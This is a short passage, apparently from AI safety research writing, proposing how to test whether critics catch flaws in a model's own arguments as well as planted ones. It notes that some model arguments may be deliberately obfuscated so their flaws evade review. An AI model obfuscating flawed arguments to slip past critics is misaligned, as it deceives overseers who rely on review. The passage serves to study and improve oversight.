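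Nobody would know in advance where the model's own flaws are, so the experimenters would have to find them afterwards, with far more resources than the critic had, by translating the argument into Lean or asking a team of specialists to search it. They could then compare how often critics found the planted flaws and the model's own. If critics found 80% of the planted flaws but only 20% of the model's own, results from planted flaws alone would greatly overstate how well critics find the flaws that models produce.

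Even the larger budget might not be enough to find the flaws in some of the model's arguments. Leaving those arguments out of the results would be a mistake, because they are the cases most likely to be obfuscated. The experimenters would still know that each conclusion was false, so they could report these arguments separately, along with how much effort went into the search.
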